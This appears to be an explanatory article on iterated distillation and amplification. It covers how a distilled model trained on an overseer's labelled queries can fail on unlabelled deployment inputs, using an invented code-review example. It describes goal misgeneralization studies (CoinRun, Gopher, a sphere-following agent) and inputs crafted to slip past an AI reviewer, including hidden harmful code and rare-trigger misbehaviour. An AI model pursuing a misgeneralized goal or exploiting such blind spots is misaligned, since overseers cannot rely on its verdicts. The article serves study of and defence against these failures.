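# Training a distilled model on queries its overseer answered and using it on inputs the overseer never saw

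## What the distilled model is trained on and what it is later asked

Iterated distillation and amplification is a method for training a machine learning model to answer questions that are too hard for one person alone. A person answers each question with help from several copies of the current model, and developers then train a model to give the same answers directly, with far less work. The person and the copies together are called the amplified overseer. The training step is called distillation, and it produces the distilled model. Paul Christiano proposed the method, which is part of scalable oversight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

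The method is meant for tasks that lack a training signal. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but it is much harder to judge which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, and evidence from a finished system takes years to arrive. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and proposes building their answers from answers to easier questions.

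After training, the distilled model is used on inputs the overseer never answered, some of them different in kind from anything in its training data. How much anyone can rely on it for these inputs depends on what the training process measured, and therefore on the details of the training loop.

### One round of the loop

Call the person H and the current model X. One round runs as follows.

1. The developers draw a question Q from a distribution of questions that they have chosen.
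2. H thinks of a subquestion that would help with Q, and a copy of X answers it. H repeats this a fixed number of times, reads the subanswers and writes a final answer A.
3. The developers train X on the pair (Q, A) by supervised learning: they adjust the model so that, given Q alone, it predicts A.
4. The improved X replaces the old one as H's helper, and the next round begins.

For the transit question, H might ask one copy to compare the costs of the two designs, another to compare their usefulness and a third to look for risks. H then weighs the results, which requires value judgments. This division of labour can be quite inefficient, but Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, the combined answer is still worth learning from.

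At the start X answers at random, so H in effect works alone and X learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simpler ones for X, and X learns these answers in turn. Throughout training, X learns from the combination of H and X, which is somewhat better than X alone.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, compares this to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero picks its moves by a slow search that calls a neural network many times, and the network is then trained to predict the outcome of the search directly. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who won, amplification has no outside standard for a good answer. The standard lies in how H chooses subquestions and combines the subanswers.

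In the 2018 design, most of X's training labels are predictions of what H would have done. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues train a "human predictor" on transcripts of H's decisions, and this model then takes H's place in producing the question-and-answer pairs for X.

X is trained to produce the overseer's final answers, but not the steps that led to them. It may reach the same answers by a completely different method, such as rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. The paper counts this as an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces is often wasteful. It also means that the overseer's use of a careful procedure is no evidence that X uses one.

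Developers can also train the distilled model to maximise a reward supplied by the amplified overseer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name "imitative amplification" for the version in which the model learns to imitate the overseer's answers.

Pace, in *Humans Consulting HCH*, describes the ideal that the loop approximates, in which a person answers questions with access to a machine that perfectly imitates the person, who also has access to the machine, and so on without end. This ideal is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". No actual training run reaches it, since each distillation is imperfect and the rounds have to stop.

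According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the loop works only if distillation produces a faster model that behaves as the overseer would have, without losing important parts of what the overseer values. The model must meet this condition on every input it will receive, but its training pairs cover only the questions that someone sampled and answered.

### An invented example

Code review is a good place to see the difference. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that automated systems now produce more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to the code) at OpenAI, and that real use revealed complications that static benchmarks had missed.

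The following example uses that setting, with an invented company and invented numbers. A software company distils a model that reads a code change and either approves it or sends it back. The amplified overseer, an engineer working with copies of the model, labelled 20,000 changes, none longer than 200 lines. In use, the model reviews 10,000 changes a day, of which 3,000 are longer than 200 lines. In a week it reviews 21,000 of these longer changes, more than the 20,000 changes the overseer labelled in total.

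### Labelled queries, deployment inputs and the gap between them

The labelled queries, D, are the inputs that have a trusted answer. In the example, they are the 20,000 short changes with the engineer's verdicts. The deployment inputs, D\*, are those the model has to act on, here the 10,000 changes a day, most of which nobody labels. (Christiano and colleagues use a letter similar to D for something different, the distribution from which they draw questions.)

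Training and test inputs are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when they are all drawn at random from one source and no draw affects another. Machine learning is most reliable in this case, because performance on a random sample is a fair guide to performance on the rest. If the company had picked its 20,000 changes at random from the stream the model now reviews, about 6,000 would have been long.

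Distribution shift is any difference between the source of the training inputs and the source of the deployment inputs. In the example, the share of long changes goes from zero to 30%, which is easy to see by counting lines. Other shifts are harder to spot, such as a new team with different habits. Some arise from the training process itself. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how this happens with a reward model, which scores another model's outputs. As the other model trains, its outputs drift away from the data the reward model learned from, and the scores become less accurate or easier to exploit. The 2018 amplification design also has this kind of shift. The human predictor must predict how H reacts to answers from X, and X keeps changing, so Christiano and colleagues have to keep retraining the predictor.

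A shift does no harm if the model has learned a rule that still holds on the new inputs. Which rule it learned depends partly on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training produce one rule rather than another when both fit the data. Christiano calls this the network's prior. Suppose every training input is either 0 or 1, and the label always equals the input. The rules y = x and y = x² both fit perfectly, however many more examples at 0 and 1 are added, so the inductive bias determines which one the model learns. At x = 3, the first rule gives 3 and the second gives 9.

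A trained network may search for outputs that score well on some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines inner alignment as the problem of making that objective match the one used to train the network. The two objectives can favor the same outputs throughout the training data but different outputs on other inputs. A model can also go wrong without any internal search. Goal misgeneralization covers both cases, and occurs when a model stays competent on new inputs but pursues something other than what correct feedback was meant to teach.

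### What the training loss measures

Write f for the distilled model and y(x) for the answer that the amplified overseer gives, or would give, on input x. Let ℓ be a penalty that equals 0 when the model agrees with the overseer and 1 when it does not. (Actual training uses a smoother penalty, which makes no difference to the argument.) Training pushes down the average penalty on the labelled queries:

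L(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y(x)) over x in D.

The company cares about a different average:

R\*(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y(x)) over x in D\*.

The first formula has no term for unlabelled deployment inputs, so two models can have the same training loss and behave quite differently on D\*, as the two rules in the arithmetic case do. Any conclusion about R\* drawn from L therefore needs a further premise connecting the two sets of inputs.

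The i.i.d. assumption is one such premise, and the example shows how far it reaches. Suppose the company trains on 18,000 of its labelled changes and tests the model on the other 2,000, picked at random. The model disagrees with the engineer on 40 of them, a rate of 2%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If short changes in use come from the same source as the labelled ones, the company can expect roughly the same rate on them. For the whole workload,

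R\* = 0.7 × (disagreement on short changes) + 0.3 × (disagreement on long changes).

The test puts the first rate at 2% but doesn't measure the second, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Overall disagreement could therefore be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%, or 140 to 3,140 changes a day. Ten times as many test cases would shrink the standard error to about 0.1 points, but if all of them were short, the range would still be 30 points wide. An experienced engineer may well have reason to expect a figure near the bottom of that range, but it would have to come from knowledge of the model or of code, since the test contains no long changes.

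Even where the i.i.d. assumption holds, training ensures only good average behaviour. Christiano made this point in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, and added that training on a distribution ensures nothing about behaviour outside it. In his extreme example, a system behaves well except in one decision out of a quadrillion, where it does something catastrophic. He prefers to treat such rare failures together with distribution shift, because in both cases the problem comes from inputs that training was unlikely to include.

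### Inputs nobody asked about and inputs nobody could answer

The formula for R\* assumes that y(x), the overseer's answer, is worth matching. This is true for some deployment inputs, called answerable queries, which the amplified overseer can answer well with the time and help it is allotted. For example, the engineer may never have received a 450-line change that adds a search page to a website, but could review it in an afternoon with the help of a few copies of the model. The company can get the missing label by having the engineer do that review, and can then check whether the model's verdict matches the engineer's.

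Another change might be 9,000 lines long and alter how a dozen services record payments. Even after using all the time and help in the budget, the engineer could only guess at the right label. The company can pay for that guess, but agreement with it wouldn't measure the model's quality, because a model that agreed might be repeating the engineer's mistake and one that disagreed might be right.

In the interview with Filan, Christiano made much the same distinction between tasks that an operator could demonstrate, or at least judge, and tasks where the operator hopes to learn from the AI which of two courses is better. One of his examples of the harder kind is an infrastructure bill, because a person shown two drafts would find it very hard to tell which is better. He added that hindsight can turn a task of the harder kind into one that people can judge. For example, people judge an email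 more easily once they have seen the reply. The software company could likewise wait a month and count the faults that each approved change had caused, though by then the model would have reviewed some 90,000 more long changes.

The length of a change is a poor guide to whether the engineer can check it. A change of 5,000 lines that renames one variable throughout a program is easy to check, while a change of twelve lines in an encryption routine may be too hard. Trębacz reported that a reviewer with access to the whole code repository does significantly better than one that sees only the changed lines, so the difficulty of a review depends partly on code outside the change. The 3,000 long changes a day therefore probably include some that the engineer could check and some that the engineer could not. A few of the 20,000 labelled changes may also have been too hard for the engineer, in which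 case D contains some guesses recorded as trusted answers.

As X improves, amplification is supposed to let the engineer, working with copies of X, answer queries that were out of reach in earlier rounds. But the copies are distilled models, and they must answer the engineer's subquestions, so Christiano and colleagues require the distribution of training questions to cover the subquestions as well as the questions of real interest. If the engineer cuts the payments change into pieces of 200 lines, each piece resembles the labelled queries in length. But the question of how forty-five such pieces work together resembles nothing in D, and a copy that answers it badly makes the overseer's verdict worse.

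Extra labels therefore help with the search page but do little for the payments change until the overseer can judge such changes better. Imitative generalization is a proposal meant to give the overseer the knowledge it lacks by having people decide how the lessons of D apply to D\*.

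## Finding where deployment inputs differ from the labelled queries

A distilled model can encounter unfamiliar inputs for several reasons. The overseer may have answered only the queries it could manage. Subquestions may look different from the questions people care about, users and their habits change over time, and some people deliberately craft unusual inputs. The model's own actions can also lead it into situations the overseer never reached. Developers can look for many of these differences in unlabelled data before collecting new labels.

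### Queries selected because they were answerable

The engineer at the software company did not label changes longer than 200 lines, because long reviews take too much time. This made the labels more reliable but kept the hardest part of the workload out of D. Changes can also be missing from D without a rule about length. Suppose the engineer gives up on one short change in twenty and the company throws those changes away. The model will still receive about 350 such changes a day (5% of 7,000), and neither its training data nor its test data contains any.

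In the 2018 amplification experiments, when the subanswers were inconsistent or did not determine an answer, the program acting as overseer returned a question mark, and the question stayed in the training set with that answer. A company could do the same by recording "could not judge" as a label, but it should count those cases separately. Christiano and colleagues left the question marks out when they measured whether the model they were training was ready for harder problems, because a model can predict them easily without having learned the task.

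### Subquestions and the 2018 experiments

The subquestions the engineer gives to copies of the model can look quite different from whole reviews. One copy might have to check whether an old function name still appears in a configuration file. Subquestions also change from round to round, because an engineer with better helpers can delegate larger pieces of work.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks. They used a hand-written program in place of a person to split each question into subquestions, and they counted how often they called the program.

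| Task | Question for X | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k applications of the same rearrangement of 64 items? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 assignments that refer to each other? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point from another in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |
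| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern such as `0**1**`? | 10,000 |

The researchers chose the distribution of training questions so that every subquestion would also come up reasonably often as a training question. This takes some care in permutation powering, where each question can lead to a series of smaller ones. To apply a rearrangement 50 times, the program queries X for the result of 25 applications, and then for the result of 25 more from there. A question about 25 applications leads to questions about 12, then 6, then 3, and the program can answer the last of these by looking up the rearrangement directly.

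The researchers picked one of the ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 with equal probability, then picked k from within it. A fifth of the questions therefore had k equal to 2 or 3, compared with about 3% if k had been drawn uniformly from 2 to 63. Every question with a larger k depends on one of these smaller questions. For wildcard search, the researchers likewise chose the number of wildcards first. On the other three tasks, they drew questions at random.

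They also started with problems of size 8 and raised the size gradually to 64, moving up a step whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. At any time, half of the problems had the current size and the rest were usually smaller, so X kept training on easier ones.

X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, but it needed only thousands of calls to the overseer program, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

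These results are good evidence that the loop can be stable when the training distribution covers the subquestions, but they don't show what happens when it doesn't. The training and test problems both ranged in size from 8 to 64, so X never had to answer anything larger than it had been trained on. Christiano and colleagues add that in a realistic setting, the designer would have to construct a distribution that covers the subquestions.

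Poor coverage of the subquestions also makes the labels less accurate. In permutation powering, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was one level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. If two subanswers are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only about 90% of the time. A developer would therefore benefit from logging the subquestions in every round and comparing them with the training questions, as well as comparing the top-level questions with deployment inputs.

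### Later months and new users

The people who send queries and their habits change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained three smaller models on the prompts and the larger models' answers, which is distillation without the amplified overseer. Each model then answered prompts from a later month, a different group of users or a different place. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" model on prompts from the same source as the test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which model's answer was better.

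The shift was measured with MAUVE, which compares how meanings are distributed in two collections of text. A score near 1 means the collections are similar, and a score near 0 means they are very different. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| Where the test prompts came from | MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the oracle | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later month | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
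| Another group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Another place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

A model loses a comparison whenever the judge prefers the other answer, even if both are usable, so the average loss rate of 73% doesn't mean that the models failed on 73% of prompts. Still, a model that wins only 1% or 2% of comparisons is clearly doing worse because of the difference in its training data. The Qwen model with 14 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion.

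The size of the measured shift was a poor predictor of how often the models lost. They lost twice as often on prompts from another group of users as on prompts from a later month, even though the other group's prompts were closer to the training data. This is probably partly because, in the comparison over time, the oracle trained on all months up to the test month, so the two models' training data came from some of the same months. In the other two comparisons, their training data came from separate groups or places.

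Seegmiller and Preum also tried perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It stayed closer to the level for random samples than the other measures did. They suspect that the models had seen so much text in their original training that they could predict most prompts well. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt resembles the labelled queries just because it has low perplexity under the distilled model.

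Collecting more data from existing sources may not help much either. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested programs that classify text as human-written or machine-written, and their accuracy fell on topics and text generators absent from the training data. Pooling several benchmarks didn't fully solve the problem.

The right answer can also change over time while the input stays the same, which researchers call concept drift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something positive. In code review, a change that uses a certain encryption library might be fine in March but unacceptable in June, after someone finds a flaw in the library. Comparing inputs can't reveal the problem because the code change looks the same in both months, so someone has to review old labels as well as new inputs.

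### Inputs that people craft

Some unusual inputs come from people who want the model to fail. A contributor might notice that the reviewer barely checks files marked as machine-generated, and hide harmful code in one. The engineer's labelled changes came from colleagues who had no reason to try this. If it works once, the contributor can do it again, so the past share of such inputs is a poor guide to their future share.

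These attacks barely affect the average error rate. Five successful attacks among 10,000 changes raise the day's rate by only 0.05 percentage points, although one of them could do more damage than all the ordinary mistakes combined. Testers may also be unable to produce the input that triggers the misbehavior. For example, a model might misbehave only when given the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor today.

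### How far a validation score can mislead

Suppose that the code reviewer wrongly approves or rejects 1% of short changes and 20% of long ones. With the company's mix of 70% short and 30% long changes, its overall error rate is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%.

Validation on held-out changes from D gives an error rate of about 1%, because all of those changes are short. The company would expect 100 errors a day and get 670, of which 600 would be on long changes.

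Counting lines would reveal this gap, but often nobody knows in advance which feature to count.

### A classifier that separates the two sets

A more general test is to train a classifier to tell labelled queries from deployment inputs. This test needs only the inputs, with no verdicts from the overseer. The developer takes equally many inputs from D and D\*, marks each with the set it came from, and trains the classifier on part of this data. If the classifier can sort the remaining inputs better than chance, the two sets differ in some way that it can detect.

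Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, turn the classifier's errors into a measure of the distance between the sets:

divergence = 2 × (1 − share of D misclassified − share of D\* misclassified).

The formula uses the best classifier from the class the developer allows. The divergence is 0 if that classifier can't separate the sets and 2 if it separates them completely. In the code example, the rule "longer than 200 lines means D\*" misclassifies nothing in D and 70% of D\*, which gives a divergence of 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6. The rule is right 65% of the time on an equal mixture of the two sets, and no classifier can be more accurate if the short changes in both sets come from the same source.

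The developer can also sort the deployment inputs by how confidently the classifier assigns them to D\* and read the ones at the top. In the example, these would be the long changes, and an engineer would see the pattern within minutes.

If every labelled change dates from last year and every deployment change from this year, a classifier with access to the dates will separate the sets perfectly without revealing any difference that matters. The developer should remove such features first. A failure to separate the sets can also mislead, because a stronger classifier might have succeeded. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, so in practice people use an approximation. The test can also miss rare inputs, since five crafted changes among 10,000 can add at most 0.001 to the divergence, which is far too little to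 notice.

Even a reliable divergence measures only how different the inputs are. The distilled model might handle a 5,000-line renaming well even though D contains nothing like it, and fail on a twelve-line encryption change that looks ordinary.

### Importance weighting

If D contains at least some inputs of each kind, the developer can correct for their proportions. In importance weighting, each labelled input counts in proportion to how much more common its kind is in D\* than in D:

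weight = share of D\* ÷ share of D.

Suppose 200 of the company's 20,000 labelled changes had been long. Long changes would then make up 1% of D and 30% of D\*, so each would get a weight of 30. Each of the 19,800 short changes would get a weight of 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.71.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the company used all 20,000 changes for testing and found the same error rates as before. The model would be wrong on 198 short changes and 40 long ones. Without weights, that is 238 errors in 20,000, or 1.2%. With weights, it is

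(198 × 0.71 + 40 × 30) ÷ 20,000 = 6.7%,

which matches the true rate in deployment.

The correction has a price, since most of the estimate now rests on 200 changes. The usual formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

20,000² ÷ (200 × 30² + 19,800 × 0.71²) ≈ 2,100.

By this measure, the 20,000 weighted changes are equivalent to about 2,100 equally weighted ones. Developers can use the same weights in training, but reweighting can make a model worse. Each long change counts as much as 42 short ones, so a few wrong labels among the 200 long changes could do significant harm.

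Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* sets out two conditions for this kind of correction. The same rule must determine the right answers in both sets, and the source of D must be able to produce every kind of input in D\*. Concept drift breaks the first condition. The company's actual data breaks the second because it contains no long changes. The weight for long changes would be 0.30 divided by zero, and there would be no labelled long change to apply it to.

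The second condition can also fail when the division seems to work. If the 200 long changes all had between 201 and 300 lines, a weight of 30 would make them stand in for all longer changes, including the 9,000-line payments change. The calculation would still produce 6.7%, but that figure would be weak evidence about the payments change.

### A bound on the error in deployment

Ben-David and colleagues combine the error on labelled data with the distance between the two sets. Their result covers models that give yes-or-no answers, such as approving a change or sending it back. With a probability that the developer chooses in advance, say 95%, it holds that

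error on D\* ≤ error on D + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ.

This divergence differs slightly from the one above. It measures the largest gap between D and D\* in how often two rules disagree, across all pairs of rules the model could have learned. If two such rules agree on every short change and disagree on every long one, half the divergence is 0.3.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on D and D\* of any single rule the model could learn. A small λ means that some such rule would work well on both short and long changes. If λ is large, no such rule exists, so the developers can't find one by training on D alone.

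They can estimate the error on D from held-out labels and the divergence from unlabelled inputs, and calculate the sampling term from a formula. They can't measure λ without labels on D\*, because it includes an error rate on D\*. For the payments change, they couldn't measure it even with the engineer's labels, which would only be guesses. Anyone who uses the bound to vouch for a model on unlabelled inputs is therefore assuming that λ is small. That may be a reasonable assumption about code review, but no amount of unlabelled data can confirm it.

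The bound is loose in the example, where the actual error rate was 6.7%. The error on D is 1% and half the divergence is 30%, so the bound is at least 31% before adding the other two terms. Even if the model got every long change wrong, its overall error would be 0.7 × 1% + 30% = 30.7%, which is a slightly tighter limit.

The sampling term loosens the bound further. It depends on the VC dimension of the class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. With 20,000 unlabelled inputs from each set and a VC dimension of only 10, the term is already about 0.42 at 95% confidence. A large neural network has a far higher VC dimension, and its sampling term would exceed 1. The bound would then be useless as a numerical limit on error, though it still gives a good account of what has to be true for training on D to work on D\*.

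### When the model's actions determine its later inputs

A classifier test needs a sample of deployment inputs. When the model acts in a sequence of steps, some of these inputs don't exist until it runs, because they depend on what it did earlier. Suppose the company lets the code reviewer ask for revisions. A bad request leads the programmer to write worse code, which the reviewer then has to judge. The engineer would never have made that request, so the labelled changes include no code like this.

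Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, illustrates the problem with a driving game. A simple model learns to predict a person's steering from the picture on the screen. It predicts well, with nearly the same error on held-out pictures as on training pictures, but when it drives the car it fails three or four times per lap. Sooner or later it steers slightly differently from the person, and the car drifts towards the edge of the road. The person rarely drove there, so the model has seen few such pictures and is more likely to make another mistake. Adding more recordings of the person's driving doesn't fix this.

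*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the number of steps, T. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the model's average error rate in situations that the expert reaches.

1. Over T steps on the expert's path, the expected number of errors is Tε. The chance that the model leaves the path at all is therefore at most Tε.
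2. Once it has left the path, it may get every remaining step wrong, which costs at most T.
3. The expected extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. A run of 100 steps can't contain more than 100 errors, so a 1% error rate on the expert's path guarantees nothing about the whole run. If each error affected only its own step, the expected number of errors would be Tε = 1.

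In a less extreme case, suppose the model has a 1% chance of a first error at each step of a 100-step run, and every step from the first error onwards is wrong. About 63% of runs then contain an error, and the average run has about 37 wrong steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the cost does grow with T² in some problems, so a better proof can't remove the square in general.

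Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε, which can be much lower when mistakes are easy to undo. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, the bound for the same T and ε is 3 instead of 100. But ε is now the error rate in the situations that the model itself reaches, which a test on the expert's recordings doesn't measure. DAgger, a training method from the same paper, has the expert label those situations.

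The T² bound also holds ε fixed as T grows, which is often too pessimistic. If developers train on complete demonstrations, a demonstration with twice as many steps provides twice as many labelled decisions. When the same rule applies at every step, the extra labels can lower the error rate per step as the sequences get longer.

A more useful measure is then δ, the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a full run. The extra cost is at most Tδ, or at most δ if the total cost of a run can't exceed 1, as in a task that either succeeds or fails. The quadratic growth disappears when δ depends on the number of demonstrations and not on their length. For this to hold, the expert must act predictably, the model must be able to represent the expert's rule, and training must use a standard loss based on the probability that the model gives to the expert's actions. This matches experiments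 on Atari games and other tasks, where the extra cost didn't rise with the length of the sequence.

A distilled model may not meet these conditions. The amplified overseer reaches its answers using several copies of the model, and a single copy may be unable to represent the same rule. The value of δ also applies only to runs that start where the demonstrations started. If the engineer demonstrated only reviews of short changes, a review that begins with a 9,000-line change is outside the demonstrations from its first step.

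## What the model may have learned instead of the overseer's judgment

A perfect score on D eliminates some rules the distilled code reviewer might have learned, but leaves many more possible than one might expect.

### How many rules fit the same labels

Suppose an engineer describes every code change by seven yes-or-no features, such as whether it adds a test and whether it touches a database. This gives 2⁷ = 128 possible kinds of change. A reviewing rule gives each kind one of two verdicts, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. If the engineer labels 100 of the 128 kinds, 28 remain unlabeled, and 2²⁸ rules (about 268 million) match every label.

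For any of the 28 unlabelled kinds, each matching rule that approves it can be paired with one that rejects it and is otherwise identical. So whatever verdict a learner gives on that kind, exactly half of the matching rules give the opposite one. Averaged over all the rules the engineer might have been following, the learner's error rate on unlabelled kinds is 50%, no matter how it learns. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses a similar example, also with seven yes-or-no inputs.

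The average gives every rule equal weight, but the vast majority of rules look like a series of coin tosses, and nobody reviews code that way. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive* (2023) points out that real datasets have much shorter descriptions than almost all data drawn the way the theorem assumes. Neural networks are also biased towards rules with short descriptions, and language models have this bias even before training, when their weights are random. This shared tendency towards simplicity helps explain why networks do so much better than chance on new inputs.

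But a preference for simple rules helps only if the labels rule out the wrong ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) analyses a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits. The learner does well when its training data are broad enough, as randomly chosen examples tend to be, but the paper gives an example in which badly chosen data mislead it. The software company's labels are not a random sample, because none of them covers a change longer than 200 lines. "Judge each part of the change separately" may fit all of these changes. If it does, adding "also check that distant parts work together" makes the rule longer without improving its fit to D.

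One response is to keep many rules that fit the training data and ask a person whenever the rules give different answers, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They warn that this can be too cautious. In the seven-feature example, the 268 million matching rules give different answers for all 28 unlabelled kinds, so the engineer would have to review every kind. To avoid this, the developer has to discard some rules in advance, which again requires judging which rules are plausible.

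### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A model with the wrong rule can fail by acting capably towards the wrong goal or by no longer acting capably. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. They define goal misgeneralization as an agent getting a low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare how likely the agent's behaviour would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed policy without one. In a small grid world, an agent that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed by this measure, while one that had memorised a path and got lost from a new starting point had a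 probability of about 7%.

Shah and colleagues extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning. In their version, the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal instead of the intended one. The model doesn't need to have desires or represent a goal internally.

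Their main example shows how this differs from incompetence. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training an expert partner often showed the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully, was penalised repeatedly, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. A code reviewer that understands long changes but applies the wrong standard is harder to catch than one that gives random verdicts on them. The random reviewer is incompetent in the same way as the agent that got stuck, and someone will probably notice.

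Goal misgeneralization also differs from learning from wrong labels. If the engineer approved insecure code and the model does the same, training worked as designed but the labels were wrong. The two can be hard to tell apart afterwards. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have learned "give an informative answer" from harmless questions, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded such answers. To distinguish these cases, a company needs to keep its labels and the instructions its overseers followed. Both problems can occur in one system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

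Making a model more capable usually reduces incompetence, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that it can make goal misgeneralization worse. An agent that predicts the results of its actions more accurately will also be better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### CoinRun

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of each level, avoids obstacles and tries to collect a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a huge variety of them.

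Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin somewhere else. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The training reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right earned the same reward on every training level, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

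A later rerun shows how a success rate can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. It could have been aiming for the coin or only picking it up in passing, and a baseline agent got the coin almost as often, in 55.50% of levels. The 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The same problem arises in code review. If 90% of long changes are sound, a model that approves everything agrees with the engineer 90% of the time, so a model's agreement rate means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

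When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that varying the coin's position prevents the failure.

This is encouraging for anyone who can get only a few extra labels, since 2% of the company's 20,000 changes is 400. But the researchers already knew which feature to vary, and their changes completely broke the link between the coin and the right-hand end. In a maze experiment in the same paper, agents trained to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region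 was quite large. By analogy, adding some 250-line changes to D might do little to stop the reviewer from judging each part separately.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues is closer to the company's problem. Agents in a grid world collected apples for a reward and could pick up shields against monsters. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always around and collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters early on but kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Their training had left out the later period without monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes, so episodes half the full length were long enough to include that period.

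It can also be hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. "Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" both explain the CoinRun result. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "go right". Without such a test, a developer might collect new labels that vary the wrong feature.

### A language model that asked "What's 6?"

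Goal misgeneralization can occur without a game or even a reward. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of the unknowns in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then gives the answer. Every expression had exactly two unknowns.

Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given 6 + 2, it often asked for the value of 6 before answering, even though its instructions were to answer once all values were known. It could do the arithmetic, and its behaviour fits the goal "ask at least one question, then answer".

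The number of unknowns was what Shah and colleagues call a fixed feature of the training data. The labelled code changes have many such features besides their length. For example, they all come from one company and predate the discovery of certain security flaws. Nobody can list all the fixed features in advance. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to fail, so their examples don't show how often a change in a fixed feature causes trouble. They suggest measuring that rate as future work.

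### Four rules and a change of 2,000 lines

Suppose a contributor submits a 2,000-line change that moves the company's login code into a shared library. The code is tidy and passes its tests, but one moved function no longer checks whether an account has been suspended. The engineer, working with copies of the model, would find this in an afternoon, so the change is an answerable query. A colleague who spends ten minutes checking each of the model's verdicts would miss it.

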